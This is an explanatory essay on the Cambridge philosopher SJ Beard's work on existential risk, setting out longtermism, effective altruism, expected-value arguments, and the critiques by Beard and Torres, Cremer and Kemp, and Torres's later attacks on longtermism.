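# SJ Beard on longtermism, effective altruism and their critics

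## Who is SJ Beard, and what are longtermism and effective altruism?

SJ Beard is a Cambridge philosopher who works on existential risk. They worked for years at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Existential risk covers any risk of human extinction and, on a wider definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, any risk of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. Beard defends Existential Risk Studies, the academic field that studies these risks, but criticises two bodies of thought that shaped it, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Longtermism is the view that one of our main moral priorities should be to make the distant future go better, and its strong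 version puts this above every other priority.

Beard published their earlier work as Simon Beard. Much of what carries their name has co-authors, so it matters which claims are Beard's alone.

### Beard's career

After a first degree in philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, Beard looked for work where philosophy would be useful. They freelanced as a researcher in the House of Lords, did research for think tanks and charities, and enrolled on a master's course in philosophy and public policy at the London School of Economics (LSE). The course disappointed them, according to *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, the Hear This Idea hosts' write-up of their 2020 podcast interview with Beard. Only the quoted lines in it are Beard's own words. The hosts also place Beard's doctorate at Oxford, apparently by mistake, since it was at the LSE according to both the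 LSE's record of the thesis and Beard's own account.

The thesis was on population ethics, the study of how to compare possible futures that contain different numbers of people with different qualities of life. The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017) had set out many of the subject's problems in his book *Reasons and Persons*. One concerns total utilitarianism, which says we should maximise the sum of well-being and so counts adding happy people as a gain. A world of ten billion people with a well-being of 100 each has a total of one trillion. A world of two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, with a well-being of 1 each, has a total of two trillion. Total utilitarianism therefore ranks the second world above the first. Parfit named this result the Repugnant Conclusion.

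In *Persons and value*, Beard (2015) rejected an assumption behind most arguments in the field, that something can make a life better or worse only by making it better or worse for the person living it. Beard argued that some closely connected stretches of a life, such as the enjoyment of "the best things in life" or an experience of great suffering, may have value beyond what they contribute to that person's overall welfare. If so, a list of everybody's welfare levels leaves out part of what makes one population better than another, and Beard argued that including that part makes a satisfactory theory possible. The thesis therefore rejected the total utilitarian method of simply adding up welfare. It still belonged to the wider family of theories that judge actions by their results, and the Cambridge Forum for Sustainability and the Environment, in a biography from Beard's postdoctoral years,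 described their research as consequentialist moral philosophy.

Beard next held a fellowship on the project "Population Ethics: Theory and Practice" at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded. Toby Ord, a co-founder of effective altruism, worked on the same project. "I really stumbled in to the existential risk community," Beard told Hear This Idea. They applied almost at once for a longer post at CSER.

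By the spring of 2017 Beard was a postdoctoral researcher there and a candidate in that year's general election. They told Talking Humanities, when explaining their candidacy, that much wrongdoing came from a habit of ignoring "the interests of future people". According to their profile at The Conversation, their research at the time included a search for alternatives to cost-benefit analysis that could take account of future generations and existential risk. They later became CSER's Academic Programme Manager. *Dr SJ Beard*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, describes how they worked across CSER's research projects and helped with its fundraising, communications and policy work.

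Beard is most likely now a Research Affiliate of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which includes CSER, though sources disagree. The CSaP page still lists Beard as a programme manager, and a CSER staff list from January 2025 lists them as a full-time Senior Research Associate. Foresight Institute's *SJ Beard*, a more recent profile in the first person, gives the affiliate post and a senior fellowship at Microsoft's AI Economy Institute. Beard also teaches AI strategy with the training organisation BlueDot Impact. The affiliate post is more likely to be current because it comes from Beard's own account and fits the institute's *People*, whose alphabetical staff directory did not list Beard between Bailey and Benn in May 2026.

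### Effective altruism and the ideas around it

Ord and William MacAskill, both Oxford philosophers, founded effective altruism around the end of the 2000s. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile account, Crary (2023) says that the movement first concentrated on poverty in the global South and animals in factory farms, and that its organisations came to direct more than four hundred million dollars a year. Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, but a person can hold one view without the other. For example, a donor can pay for malaria nets because they save the most lives per pound and have no opinion about the distant future. In *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future*, the philosopher who blogs as nescio13 (2026) criticises MacAskill's longtermism but not his effective altruism.

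In practice, expected value connects longtermism and effective altruism. It is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one programme will certainly save 100 lives, while another has a 1% chance of saving 50,000 and otherwise saves nobody. The first has an expected value of 100 lives, and the second has an expected value of 0.01 × 50,000, or 500 lives. A donor who goes by expected value therefore picks the second, knowing that it has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

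Transhumanism, the view that humanity should use technology to overcome its biological limits, belongs to the same history. Beard and the philosopher Émile P. Torres later classed it as the first of three "waves" in the study of existential risk. In an interview on their CSER staff page, *SJ Beard, Academic Programme Manager and Senior Research Associate*, Beard accepts that transhumanism or space colonisation might save humanity from its present dangers, but adds that both may turn out to be "impossible, infeasible, undesirable, or simply take too long".

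### From future people to extinction

Longtermists usually begin with the modest claims that future people matter morally, that there may be a great many of them, and that what people do now can affect how their lives go. They need several more steps to conclude that reducing the risk of extinction comes first.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the opposite. If the surviving 1% could eventually rebuild, only the second war would prevent all the generations that might have followed. The entry *Derek Parfit* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, says this argument led many effective altruists to focus on extinction.

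The philosopher Nick Beckstead estimated the loss from extinction in a calculation that Hear This Idea reproduce. He assumed that humanity has at least a 1% chance of lasting another billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion years, presumably by settling space. The expected length of the human future is then at least 0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion years, or 10 billion years. If extinction would cause the loss of 10 billion years, a project that lowers its probability by one in a million is worth 10,000 years of human existence in expectation. With a population of today's size, that is far more life than everyone now living has left in total. By this calculation, hardly any programme that helps only present people is worth as much.

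Each input can be challenged. The sum gives a life in the distant future the same weight as a life today. Beard no longer accepts this. The abstract of a 2024 paper they co-wrote, listed on their PhilPeople page, argues that moral concern for future well-being should diminish over time, partly because of special duties and concerns about equality. The sum also assumes that future lives will be good. If most of them were not worth living, a longer future would be worse.

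Another assumption is that it is a loss when happy people never come to exist. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *How important is population ethics* (2014) gives the example of Linda, who would have had a happy life if her parents had met, but they never do. Total utilitarians think the world would have been better with Linda in it. Defenders of "person-affecting" views think we improve the world by making people happy, not by creating happy people, so for them nobody misses out by never being born after an extinction. Philosophers are far from settling this. Greaves (2017), in *Population axiology*, surveyed the main theories and found that they all face objections that at least appear serious. Impossibility theorems explain why by showing that, for various lists of principles that all seem compelling, no theory can satisfy the whole list.

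Other premises concern what anyone can know. In the podcast episode *David Thorstad evidence uncertainty and existential risk*, the hosts ask whether estimates of the future population should rest on the theoretical capacity of the universe or on ordinary demographic projections. The choice matters a great deal because nearly all of Beckstead's 10 billion years come from the scenario in which humanity lasts for 100 trillion years. The hosts also ask how anyone can meaningfully think about influencing events thousands of years away. Even a donor who trusts the estimates must accept that a tiny chance of an enormous gain can outweigh a near certainty of helping someone now. Finally, preventing extinction comes first only if no other way of improving the long-term future does better and no duty to people alive today overrides the calculation.

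Few of these premises are needed for the much weaker conclusion that extinction would be a grave wrong and deserves more attention than it gets. Beard has worked on two arguments for this conclusion with co-authors. One starts from an idea Parfit sent off just before he died. A good life is good *for* me and never existing is not, even though existing may not be *better* for me, since if I had never existed there would be no me to be worse off. Parfit proposed to rewrite person-affecting theories in terms of what is "more good for" someone, so that they could count the loss of future lives. Beard told Hear This Idea that they find the solution brilliant but that most people think "it makes no sense whatsoever". With the philosopher Patrick Kaczmarek, Beard has argued that Parfit's proposal lets person-affecting theories explain why extinction would be wrong.

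The other argument is based on what we owe past generations. They gave up life, limb and livelihood for posterity, and humanity would wrong them by choosing to end itself, because that would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. This argument does not depend on claims about trillions of unborn people. It also gives no reason to rank preventing extinction above every other cause, because the debt to our ancestors does not grow with the number of descendants we might have.

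### Beard and effective altruism, 2020 to 2022

Beard's early closeness to effective altruism came largely through Parfit. In the 2020 interview they call *Reasons and Persons* "my favourite book ever" and describe travelling to Stockholm, where Parfit was receiving a prize, to ask if they could talk. Parfit said no, but he later read Beard's thesis, called it brilliant and invited Beard to Oxford. Beard admired his willingness to stay with a problem for decades without solving it. They also thought him not very practical, and said he trusted other people to come along and use his arguments.

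Those other people included effective altruists. The interview's hosts write of "Parfit's children", among whom they count Beard, MacAskill, Ord and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves. Beard said that many of Parfit's heirs had left ordinary philosophy jobs for the existential risk movement or the effective altruism movement, and that "they're working to actually make a big difference". Beard went further in a biographical essay on Parfit from the same year, which the EA Forum entry quotes. Parfit never wrote the book in which he meant to apply his ethics to real problems, but Beard thought this hardly mattered, because Parfit had inspired people to work in effective altruism and given them sound arguments that everyone can and should do much more good than they do. Beard wrote the essay alone, so it is the best evidence of how warmly they regarded the movement in 2020, though they did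 not declare themselves a member in it.

Beard had complaints about existential risk research at the time. They told Hear This Idea that much of the field consisted of "bold speculation" and vague calls for better governance. They disliked requests for a list of the top five risks, since what matters about a risk is how far we can reduce it. They also found it odd that people who think constantly about the long-term future knew so little about earlier writers on extinction, from Kant to Mary Shelley. These complaints are about how researchers work, and in the lines the hosts quote, Beard doesn't object to the moral case for longtermism.

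In February 2022 Beard was the guest on a podcast episode titled "The Heart of Effective Altruism". The announcement, CSER's *21st Talks, The Heart of Effective Altruism with Dr. SJ Beard* (2022), lists the topics as humanity's far future, how ethics develops across generations, and the psychology of people who try to do as much good as they can. The show presumably chose the title, so it is weak evidence of Beard's allegiance. The episode's page, On What Matters' *The Heart of Effective Altruism with Dr. SJ Beard*, quotes Beard as saying "We are motivated by what we believe we can achieve", much more than by what we think we ought to do.

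That claim is about psychology, and it is awkward for a movement that recruits largely by arguing about what people ought to do. Someone could accept every premise of the case for reducing extinction risk and still do nothing because they cannot see what they would change. Beard gives similar advice in the CSER staff interview. When people ask what they should worry about most, Beard tells them to be curious instead, because worry "isn't a very motivating emotion".

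## What do Beard and Torres find wrong, and right, in the longtermist approach?

In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (2024), a history of the study of existential risk, Beard and Torres argue that longtermism brought the field money, researchers and institutions, but also tied it to values that most people do not share. They released the first version in 2020 as S. J. Beard and Phil Torres, partly to help researchers think more critically about their own work. In September 2024 it became the opening chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, which Beard edited with Tom Hobson. The history in the reprint still stops at 2020, though the notes cite later work by Torres, who had by then become a much fiercer critic of longtermism. The chapter does not identify who wrote which parts, so it is evidence of what Beard was willing to sign jointly, but not of what Beard would have written alone.

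### Three waves

Beard and Torres date the field's beginning to a 2002 paper by Bostrom and divide what followed into three "waves". They also call the waves paradigms, using the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's term for sets of concepts and practices. The waves differ in how they define existential risk, what they value, and how they classify and study the risks.

The first wave, the transhumanist one, produced Bostrom's wider definition of existential risk, which counts a permanent loss of potential as well as extinction. Bostrom measured that potential by combining transhumanism with total utilitarianism. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support 10²³ biological people per century, or some 10³⁸ simulated people if our descendants turned planets into computers. Next to such a future, he wrote, wars and epidemics may be "mere ripples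 on the surface of the great sea of life". He therefore proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that tells us to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. Some longtermists now reject the rule. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other ways of improving the long-term future are comparable in expected value to avoiding existential disaster.

Transhumanist researchers mostly sorted risks by cause, such as asteroids, engineered pandemics or AI, and looked for ways to break the chain between cause and catastrophe. This works only if there are few such chains and they are simple enough to model. Some researchers also used the "doomsday argument", which the philosopher John Leslie defended at length. In it, you treat yourself as a random pick from all the humans who will ever live. Up to 100 billion people have lived so far. The chance that a random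 person is among the first 100 billion is one in two if the final total is 200 billion, but one in a thousand if it is 100 trillion. Our being among the first 100 billion is therefore evidence for the smaller total, and so for an earlier extinction. Beard and Torres note that outsiders are generally sceptical of such reasoning.

Effective altruists built the longtermist wave after 2009. They had no prior commitment to transhumanism, but they wanted to create as much value as possible. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord redefined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, and defined "existential hope" as the opposite. Their definition can cover a global dictatorship that oppresses people for a time and then collapses, which Bostrom's definition excludes because the loss is not permanent. Longtermists rely on expected value and on Bayesian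 probability, which treats a probability as a degree of belief, revised as evidence comes in. Under this approach, people can assign a probability to any outcome, however thin the evidence, and no outcome gets a probability of zero. This encouraged researchers to survey experts, build simple models and publish their own best guesses.

Researchers in the most recent wave study how complex systems fail, and they do not have to agree on one moral theory. Many came from disaster studies, environmental science or public policy. Their definitions are looser. Some speak of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and others prefer "global catastrophic risk", which one definition puts at the death of roughly 10% or more of the world's population, or comparable damage. Beard and Torres place themselves in this wave.

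Beard and Torres warn that the waves are not cohesive groups, that many scholars have moved between them, and that the later ones have not replaced the earlier ones. In their own examples, Bostrom starts the transhumanist wave and returns in the systems wave with a classification of civilisation's vulnerabilities. Cotton-Barratt helped write both the longtermist definition of existential risk and a paper on resilience that the chapter counts as systems work. Torres's *Facing disaster* (2019) put climate change and biodiversity loss among the greatest dangers of the century, but described them in longtermist terms, as threats of a "significant loss of expected value". Conversely, Nathaniel Cooke has used the EA Forum to teach effective altruists how disaster researchers think about risk.

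Beard and Torres open the chapter by hoping that the waves offer complementary perspectives on a common problem, and end it by calling longtermism and the systems approach "in many ways incompatible". Both can be true, because someone who studies fragile food systems can use a longtermist's estimate of the chance of a nuclear war, but the two may still disagree about how much anyone should spend on preventing it.

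### Unpopular values

Beard and Torres write that if the field exists to subjugate nature, explore posthuman life and create some 10⁴⁶ future people, most people are likely to "conclude that the field is absurd", because they do not share those goals. In the anthology's next chapter, *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) also object that the field's values do not represent most of humanity.

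Beard and Torres object to effective altruism's impersonal ethics, which gives equal weight to everyone's well-being, whoever and wherever they are, including people who may never exist. They say many people, including most philosophers, reject this view. They cite a survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, but it asked about broad families of moral theory, so it supports the claim only indirectly. Effective altruists ask us to rethink kindness, dignity and responsibility until we can justify them from a universal point of view. Beard and Torres quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who wondered why we shouldn't instead judge that point of view by our own values: "Perhaps it is the universal gaze that cannot withstand our ethical scrutiny."

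Beard and Torres say of both waves that an unpopular view can still be correct. Counting supporters cannot settle whether future lives matter as much as present ones, just as it could not settle whether slavery was wrong. They mostly raise unpopularity as a problem for a field that claims to act for all humanity and needs governments and the public to cooperate. They think values that few others shared led the transhumanists to concentrate on a few technological risks and made it harder for both waves to work with other people.

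They also connect the field's values to who works in it. The community is "overwhelmingly white, male, able-bodied, and English speaking", they write, adding that they partly fit this description themselves. They cite a reanalysis of 40 studies in which men preferred utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas more strongly than women did, and suggest that a field with more women might rely less on decision-theoretic calculations. The reanalysis is weak support for this, because we can infer little from an average difference about the particular women who choose to study extinction. Greaves, the woman who set up Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, works on these calculations herself.

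### Bostrom's sum

To show how longtermists use expected value, Beard and Torres quote a calculation by Bostrom. He supposes that the future could contain 10⁵⁴ years of subjective life, and gives this figure only a 1% chance of being right. He then asks what it would be worth to reduce existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. That is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰. The expected gain is:

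10⁵⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² years of life

At 100 years per life, this comes to 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom gives a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is only 10²⁰. The choice of unit does not explain the gap, because his 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" has the same sentence but starts from 10⁵² lives, and 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ is again 10³⁰. A reader who posted *help me understand this expected value calculation* found the same discrepancy, and another reader confirmed it. Bostrom's figure is too small by a factor of ten billion, and Beard and Torres quote it without correcting it. The error does not affect the argument, since even 10²⁰ lives is more than ten billion times the number of people now alive.

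Anyone who accepts this calculation should prefer this tiny reduction in risk to saving a billion people for certain. Longtermists can take that as a reason to work on existential risk, but Beard and Torres point out that one can instead conclude that a theory with this implication must be wrong. Effective altruists know the problem as "Pascal's mugging". A stranger says he will create an immense amount of happiness if you do as he asks. You are almost sure that he is lying, but if he promises enough happiness, obeying him has the higher expected value.

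The reversed argument shows that there is a mistake in the reasoning, but not where it is. One possible mistake is multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous values. A person could stop doing this, still care about future people as much as about present ones, and work on risks they have a fair chance of reducing.

The figure of 10⁵⁴ may also be at fault. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series on how such estimates get inflated, the philosopher David Thorstad quotes a more conservative calculation from the same paper by Bostrom, which leaves out space settlement and simulated minds and arrives at 10¹⁶ lives. Bostrom considers reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, which is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or a hundred million lives. But if we keep the earlier reduction of 10⁻²⁰, the gain is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻²⁰, or one ten-thousandth of a life. Nobody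 would let a billion people die for that, so the shocking conclusion depends almost entirely on how large a future we assume.

The value of reducing extinction risk now also depends on the risk later. In a model on the Uehiro Centre's blog, humanity faces an extinction risk r in each century, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v / r, where v is the value of one century. If r is 20%, removing this century's risk completely is worth at most five centuries, because humanity would probably not last very long afterwards. That is a lot, but far less than 10³⁰ lives. Someone who thinks we live in very dangerous times therefore needs a reason to expect the danger to fall later before concluding that reducing it now has astronomical value.

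### What longtermism gave the field

According to Beard and Torres, effective altruism's greatest contribution was resources. Effective altruists helped to found CSER in 2012, the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. They also supported older organisations such as the Future of Humanity Institute, brought in new researchers and improved the field's reputation. And they made the field pay more attention to biological catastrophes, which earlier researchers had rather neglected.

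Beard and Torres suggest that dependence on this support may have led some researchers to keep quiet about problems in effective altruism, for fear that funders would take their money elsewhere. They offer little evidence. In a note, they admit that such claims are hard to verify and point to one possible case, compiled by the researcher Simon Knutsson, without saying whether his allegations are true. The worry is plausible in any small field with a few large funders, but they don't show that anyone censored themselves.

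Beard and Torres also accept one of the longtermists' main points about ethics. They write that every mainstream moral theory seems to imply that causing human extinction, or even allowing it, would be a profound wrong, although most theories give that wrong less weight than traditional utilitarianism does. People can therefore work to prevent extinction without being longtermists. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save, in expectation, about 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, even without counting future people. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, from Greaves's Global Priorities Institute, similarly states that nobody needs to be a longtermist to worry about the largest risks, since standard cost-benefit reasoning might be enough.

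In their introduction to the anthology, Beard and Hobson observe that consequentialism and Bayesian reasoning still guide much of the research, even though they are "not directly related" to existential risk. That is a fair description of the subject matter, since an asteroid is dangerous on any moral theory. But the choice of theory still matters in practice, because people with different theories can agree that extinction would be a terrible wrong and disagree by a factor of billions about how much to give up to prevent it.

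### Hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures

The systems wave borrows much of its vocabulary from disaster studies. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, added vulnerability and exposure to the hazards that earlier researchers had studied. In Beard and Torres's example, the hazard, or what destroys us, is a supervolcanic eruption. The vulnerability, or how we perish, is the failure of agriculture around the world. The exposure, which links the two, is the loss of sunlight as ash spreads through the upper atmosphere.

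The distinction gives researchers more places to intervene. Nobody can stop a supervolcano, but governments can store food or develop crops that grow in dim light. Historical studies suggest that even a small shock can bring down an already fragile society, so a harvest failure that one civilisation survives might destroy another. Beard and Torres conclude that studying only hazards could make us less safe, because removing each hazard may create an illusion of security while the fragility remains.

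A group at CSER applied similar thinking in 2018. They asked which critical systems a threat would break, how the damage would spread around the world, and why people would fail to prevent or limit it. A regional famine, for example, breaks a critical system but threatens humanity only if the damage spreads. The drawback is that almost anything can contribute to a catastrophe in a complex system, whereas a list of causes was short enough to divide among researchers.

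### "Sexy" and "unsexy" risks

The lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann (2019) offered an explanation of why researchers had overlooked so many of these slower dangers in *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, which distinguished "sexy" risks from "unsexy" ones. Sexy risks, such as asteroid impacts and hostile AI, are easy to assign to a discipline and would strike suddenly, and many of them fit a flattering view of human ingenuity. Unsexy risks include soil erosion, freshwater scarcity and the loss of biodiversity. They cut across disciplines, result from ordinary behaviour such as having children and earning a living, and build up so slowly that people get used to each change.

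For Beard and Torres, the distinction reflects a change in ethics as well as in subject matter. Kuhlemann holds that extinction would be bad because it would harm the people alive at the time, not because of the value a longer future would have contained. On this view, a catastrophe that kills everyone is not much worse than one that kills nearly everyone, so researchers should study both. But the view also implies that the worse of Parfit's two nuclear wars is only about 1% worse than the other, and readers who share Parfit's intuition will think Kuhlemann has left out most of what is bad about extinction.

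The labels explain well why some risks get more attention than others, but they are less useful for deciding which risks deserve it, since a risk can be both exciting and serious. Kuhlemann's main example, overpopulation, is also the most contentious. She campaigns on population issues and considers overpopulation the most neglected danger of all. Beard and Torres write elsewhere in the chapter that some early books on population growth and environmental collapse were "dripping with racial prejudice", but they do not return to the point when they present her argument.

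### Which risks should come first?

Effective altruists usually rank problems by how neglected, tractable and important they are. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded, still does something similar. Its guide, *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, puts the risks from advanced AI first. The organisation ranks engineered pandemics above climate change because it considers them potentially more destructive and because climate change already attracts over ten times as much investment.

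Beard and Torres object that "importance" builds in a set of values. A ranking that counts every possible future person will favour anything that might cause extinction, whereas one that counts only people now alive will give more weight to malaria or drought. They prefer an account, whose source they do not name, that replaces importance with three properties:

- **Significance** is how widely the consequences would spread, across the world and across generations.
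- **Urgency** is how soon the danger is likely to arrive. Climate change is already happening, whereas self-replicating nanobots are probably decades away.
- **Ineluctability** is how unavoidable the danger is on civilisation's present course. A risk that we must overcome to survive comes before one that may never arise.

Beard and Torres keep neglectedness and tractability, so they repair the effective altruists' framework rather than fully replace it. They also think their version favours environmental and political problems over dangers that are further off, speculative and avoidable.

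The new criteria are an improvement in one respect, because they require researchers to state when a danger might arrive and whom it would affect instead of combining both in a single estimate of value. But they still depend on value judgments. Significance includes effects on later generations, so somebody has to decide how much those generations count. It also measures how widely a harm spreads but not how severe it is. The chapter gives no rule for combining the three properties, so it doesn't establish whether an urgent regional danger should come before a distant global one.

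Ranking dangers by ineluctability, or how unavoidable they are, causes a further problem. Beard and Torres deny that dangerous technologies are inevitable, and ask why humanity could not stop research on a superintelligence that does not share its values. If humanity could, this danger is avoidable and should rank lower. But an avoidable danger may be the best one to work on, because the work can succeed. People might also fail to avoid it because they had ranked it low.

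The criteria also don't clearly favour the environment over AI. In *Facing disaster*, Torres had already listed algorithms that surpass human intelligence and do not share human values among three "Great Challenges" that deserve immediate attention. 80,000 Hours reports that AI has since advanced even faster than it expected. AI now counts as much more urgent than it did in 2020, and Beard and Torres could move it up the list without changing their ethics.

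Better criteria cannot settle the disagreements about values that ethical pluralism allows. Suppose a funder must choose between soil conservation and AI safety. Someone who wants to maximise future well-being and someone who cares only about people now alive may choose differently even if they agree on every fact. The funder can look for projects that both would support, such as securing food supplies, which would help after a volcanic eruption, a nuclear war or an ordinary bad harvest. If no such project is available, the funder has to favour one set of values over the other. Beard and Torres want the field to recruit from more disciplines and more parts of the world, which would bring more values into the discussion but would not settle how the funder should choose between them.

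## Where does Beard stand on the critiques by Cremer, Kemp and Torres, and on FTX?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp think the wider public should help settle disagreements like the one over soil conservation and AI safety. Cremer was an early-career researcher in the effective altruist community, and Kemp was Beard's colleague at CSER. They released the first version of "Democratising Risk" in late 2021, the same year Torres began calling longtermism a dangerous ideology. Beard's views are much closer to Cremer and Kemp's than to Torres's later views, though most of the evidence for this comes from texts Beard co-wrote or co-edited.

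### "Democratising Risk"

Cremer and Kemp criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, a mix of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism that they say has dominated the field since Bostrom's first papers. By May 2021, his two main papers on existential risk had 1,046 citations between them, while the paper by Liu and colleagues on vulnerability and exposure had 24. Cremer and Kemp admit the comparison is imperfect, and Bostrom's papers were also older.

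Cremer and Kemp argue that few people share the values behind this approach. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and total utilitarians must be a smaller group still. Of the 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association who answered a survey in 2007, 90% were men. Most people would probably also reject Bostrom's definition of existential risk if they knew it implied that humanity living sustainably and fairly for a billion years, but without major technological progress, would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would be. Like Beard and Torres, Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be correct. But they argue that because nobody knows which moral theory is right, it is risky to let a small group with unusual values decide which dangers everyone else should face.

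They also think the field's methods are crude. Researchers tend to take one hazard at a time and ask whether it could kill everyone, when they should ask how much it adds to the overall chance of extinction. For example, governments might one day cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere. That doesn't look like a global catastrophe in itself, but if a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption stopped the spraying for a long time, the warming it had been hiding would arrive very quickly. Someone who studied each hazard separately would miss this. Beard agrees with Kemp here. According to Beard and Hobson, Beard and Kemp argue in a joint chapter that people who ask whether climate change "is an existential risk" misunderstand the nature of risk.

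Beard seems more willing than Cremer and Kemp to keep using numbers. Cremer and Kemp say that expected value is unsuitable for judging how our actions affect the long-term future, because the probabilities are guesses and the calculation hides choices about what to value. Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods researchers use to estimate the probability of existential hazards. According to Beard and Hobson's summary, the three found no perfect method and recommended using several, more rigorously and more openly.

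Cremer and Kemp complained that the field gave AI priority over better-understood dangers because of speculation about systems nobody had built. This complaint is weaker now because AI has advanced so much since 2021. But they also asked why researchers who thought AI so dangerous recommended safety work instead of a moratorium, and that question has become more pressing. They deny that powerful technologies are inevitable. After the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, a 1976 convention banned the hostile use of weather modification, and the ban seems to have curtailed further research.

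Their most serious charge is that the study of existential risk could itself cause a catastrophe. Governments often use emergencies to take powers they later keep, and no emergency could be larger than the threat of extinction. Bostrom has considered a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, to stop small groups from using some future technology to destroy civilisation. The obvious alternative is not to develop such a technology. But Bostrom's definition counts a permanent end to technological progress as an existential catastrophe, which makes surveillance look more necessary than it is. Cremer and Kemp fear that a future autocrat could use longtermist arguments to justify a dictatorship, though they don't accuse longtermists of wanting one.

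Cremer and Kemp propose that researchers study the probability of extinction separately from how bad it would be, state their moral and factual assumptions, and learn from fields such as disaster studies and climate science. Above all, they want researchers to recruit people with more varied beliefs and submit policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens. They cite theoretical work in which diverse groups solve problems better than groups of more capable but similar people, and evidence that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely.

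This is a good case for consulting the public, but it doesn't show that the public would protect future generations. Voters have a stronger interest in avoiding a catastrophe that would kill them than in avoiding one after their deaths. The United States was also a democracy when it gave the president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, an example Cremer and Kemp themselves use. They could reply that voters weren't consulted on that decision.

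Beard shares their wish to involve more people. Foresight Institute's *Can You Build a Great Future by Just Being a Good Person?*, the summary of a podcast interview with Beard, lists as one topic why decisions about AI and global risk need a broad mix of people and not only experts. The wording is the hosts', but Beard was speaking without co-authors, so the summary is some of the more direct evidence of Beard's own view.

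### Pressure over publication

By Cremer's account, "Democratising Risk" went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and its authors lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some senior scholars tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders who shared the views it criticised. Cremer did not know whether this fear was justified. MacAskill replied publicly that he was sorry to hear about this and would be glad to fund serious criticism of effective altruism and longtermism.

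Both accounts may be accurate, because researchers can censor themselves out of fear of a funder who would have welcomed the criticism. Cremer did not name the people in her account, but her testimony is more direct than anything Beard and Torres offered when they raised the same worry in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*.

The fear is understandable, since a few donors paid for much of the field. Cremer and Kemp calculated that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI alone. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer added that effective altruist donors also paid for think tanks and journalism, and argued that this eventually damages intellectual rigour and fairness. The technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn likewise co-founded and backed CSER.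 Such funding did not silence everyone, since Beard and Kemp criticised the field's dominant ideas while working there.

Cremer went further than Beard and Torres in demanding changes to how the movement spends its money. She wanted it to break up its large funding bodies, protect whistle-blowers and give ordinary members more control over grants.

### Torres turns against longtermism

In early 2021 Torres released a short book against longtermism, but still said they wanted to "help rehabilitate" the idea. Later that year, in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), an essay for the magazine Current Affairs, they called longtermism "an immensely dangerous ideology" and compared it to a religion. Torres, who had spent several months as a visiting scholar at CSER, wrote that three colleagues had since withdrawn from joint projects under pressure from longtermists.

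Torres asks readers to imagine a choice between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting 0.00000000001% of the 10²³ people who might live in our part of the universe. The second option would benefit ten billion people. Torres says longtermists must choose it because that is ten times as many.

The example leaves out the probability of success. If both options would do each person the same amount of good, the second has the higher expected value only if its chance of working is above one in ten. Longtermists can offset a low probability by assuming an even larger future, as Bostrom does, but the choice is less automatic than Torres suggests.

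Torres also leaves out important qualifications. They quote Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three, and four", but he limits this to standard utilitarians at the start of the sentence. They quote his description of civilisational collapse as "a small misstep for mankind", but not the next sentence, where he suggests that we should perhaps regard collapse and existential catastrophe as equally "unimaginably bad". But Torres did not invent the attitude they object to, since Bostrom did write that humanity should not "fritter" resources away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy".

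In the 2023 magazine interview *Why Effective Altruism and "Longtermism" Are Toxic Ideologies*, Torres warns that believers in longtermism may neglect people who are suffering now, and that some may come to think violence is justified if it secures an enormously valuable future. Torres admits that many longtermists give money to relieve poverty. As evidence for the danger of violence, Torres cites earlier utopian movements that became violent and Bostrom's defence of pre-emptive force in some circumstances. This evidence shows how somebody could misuse the theory, but not how likely that is.

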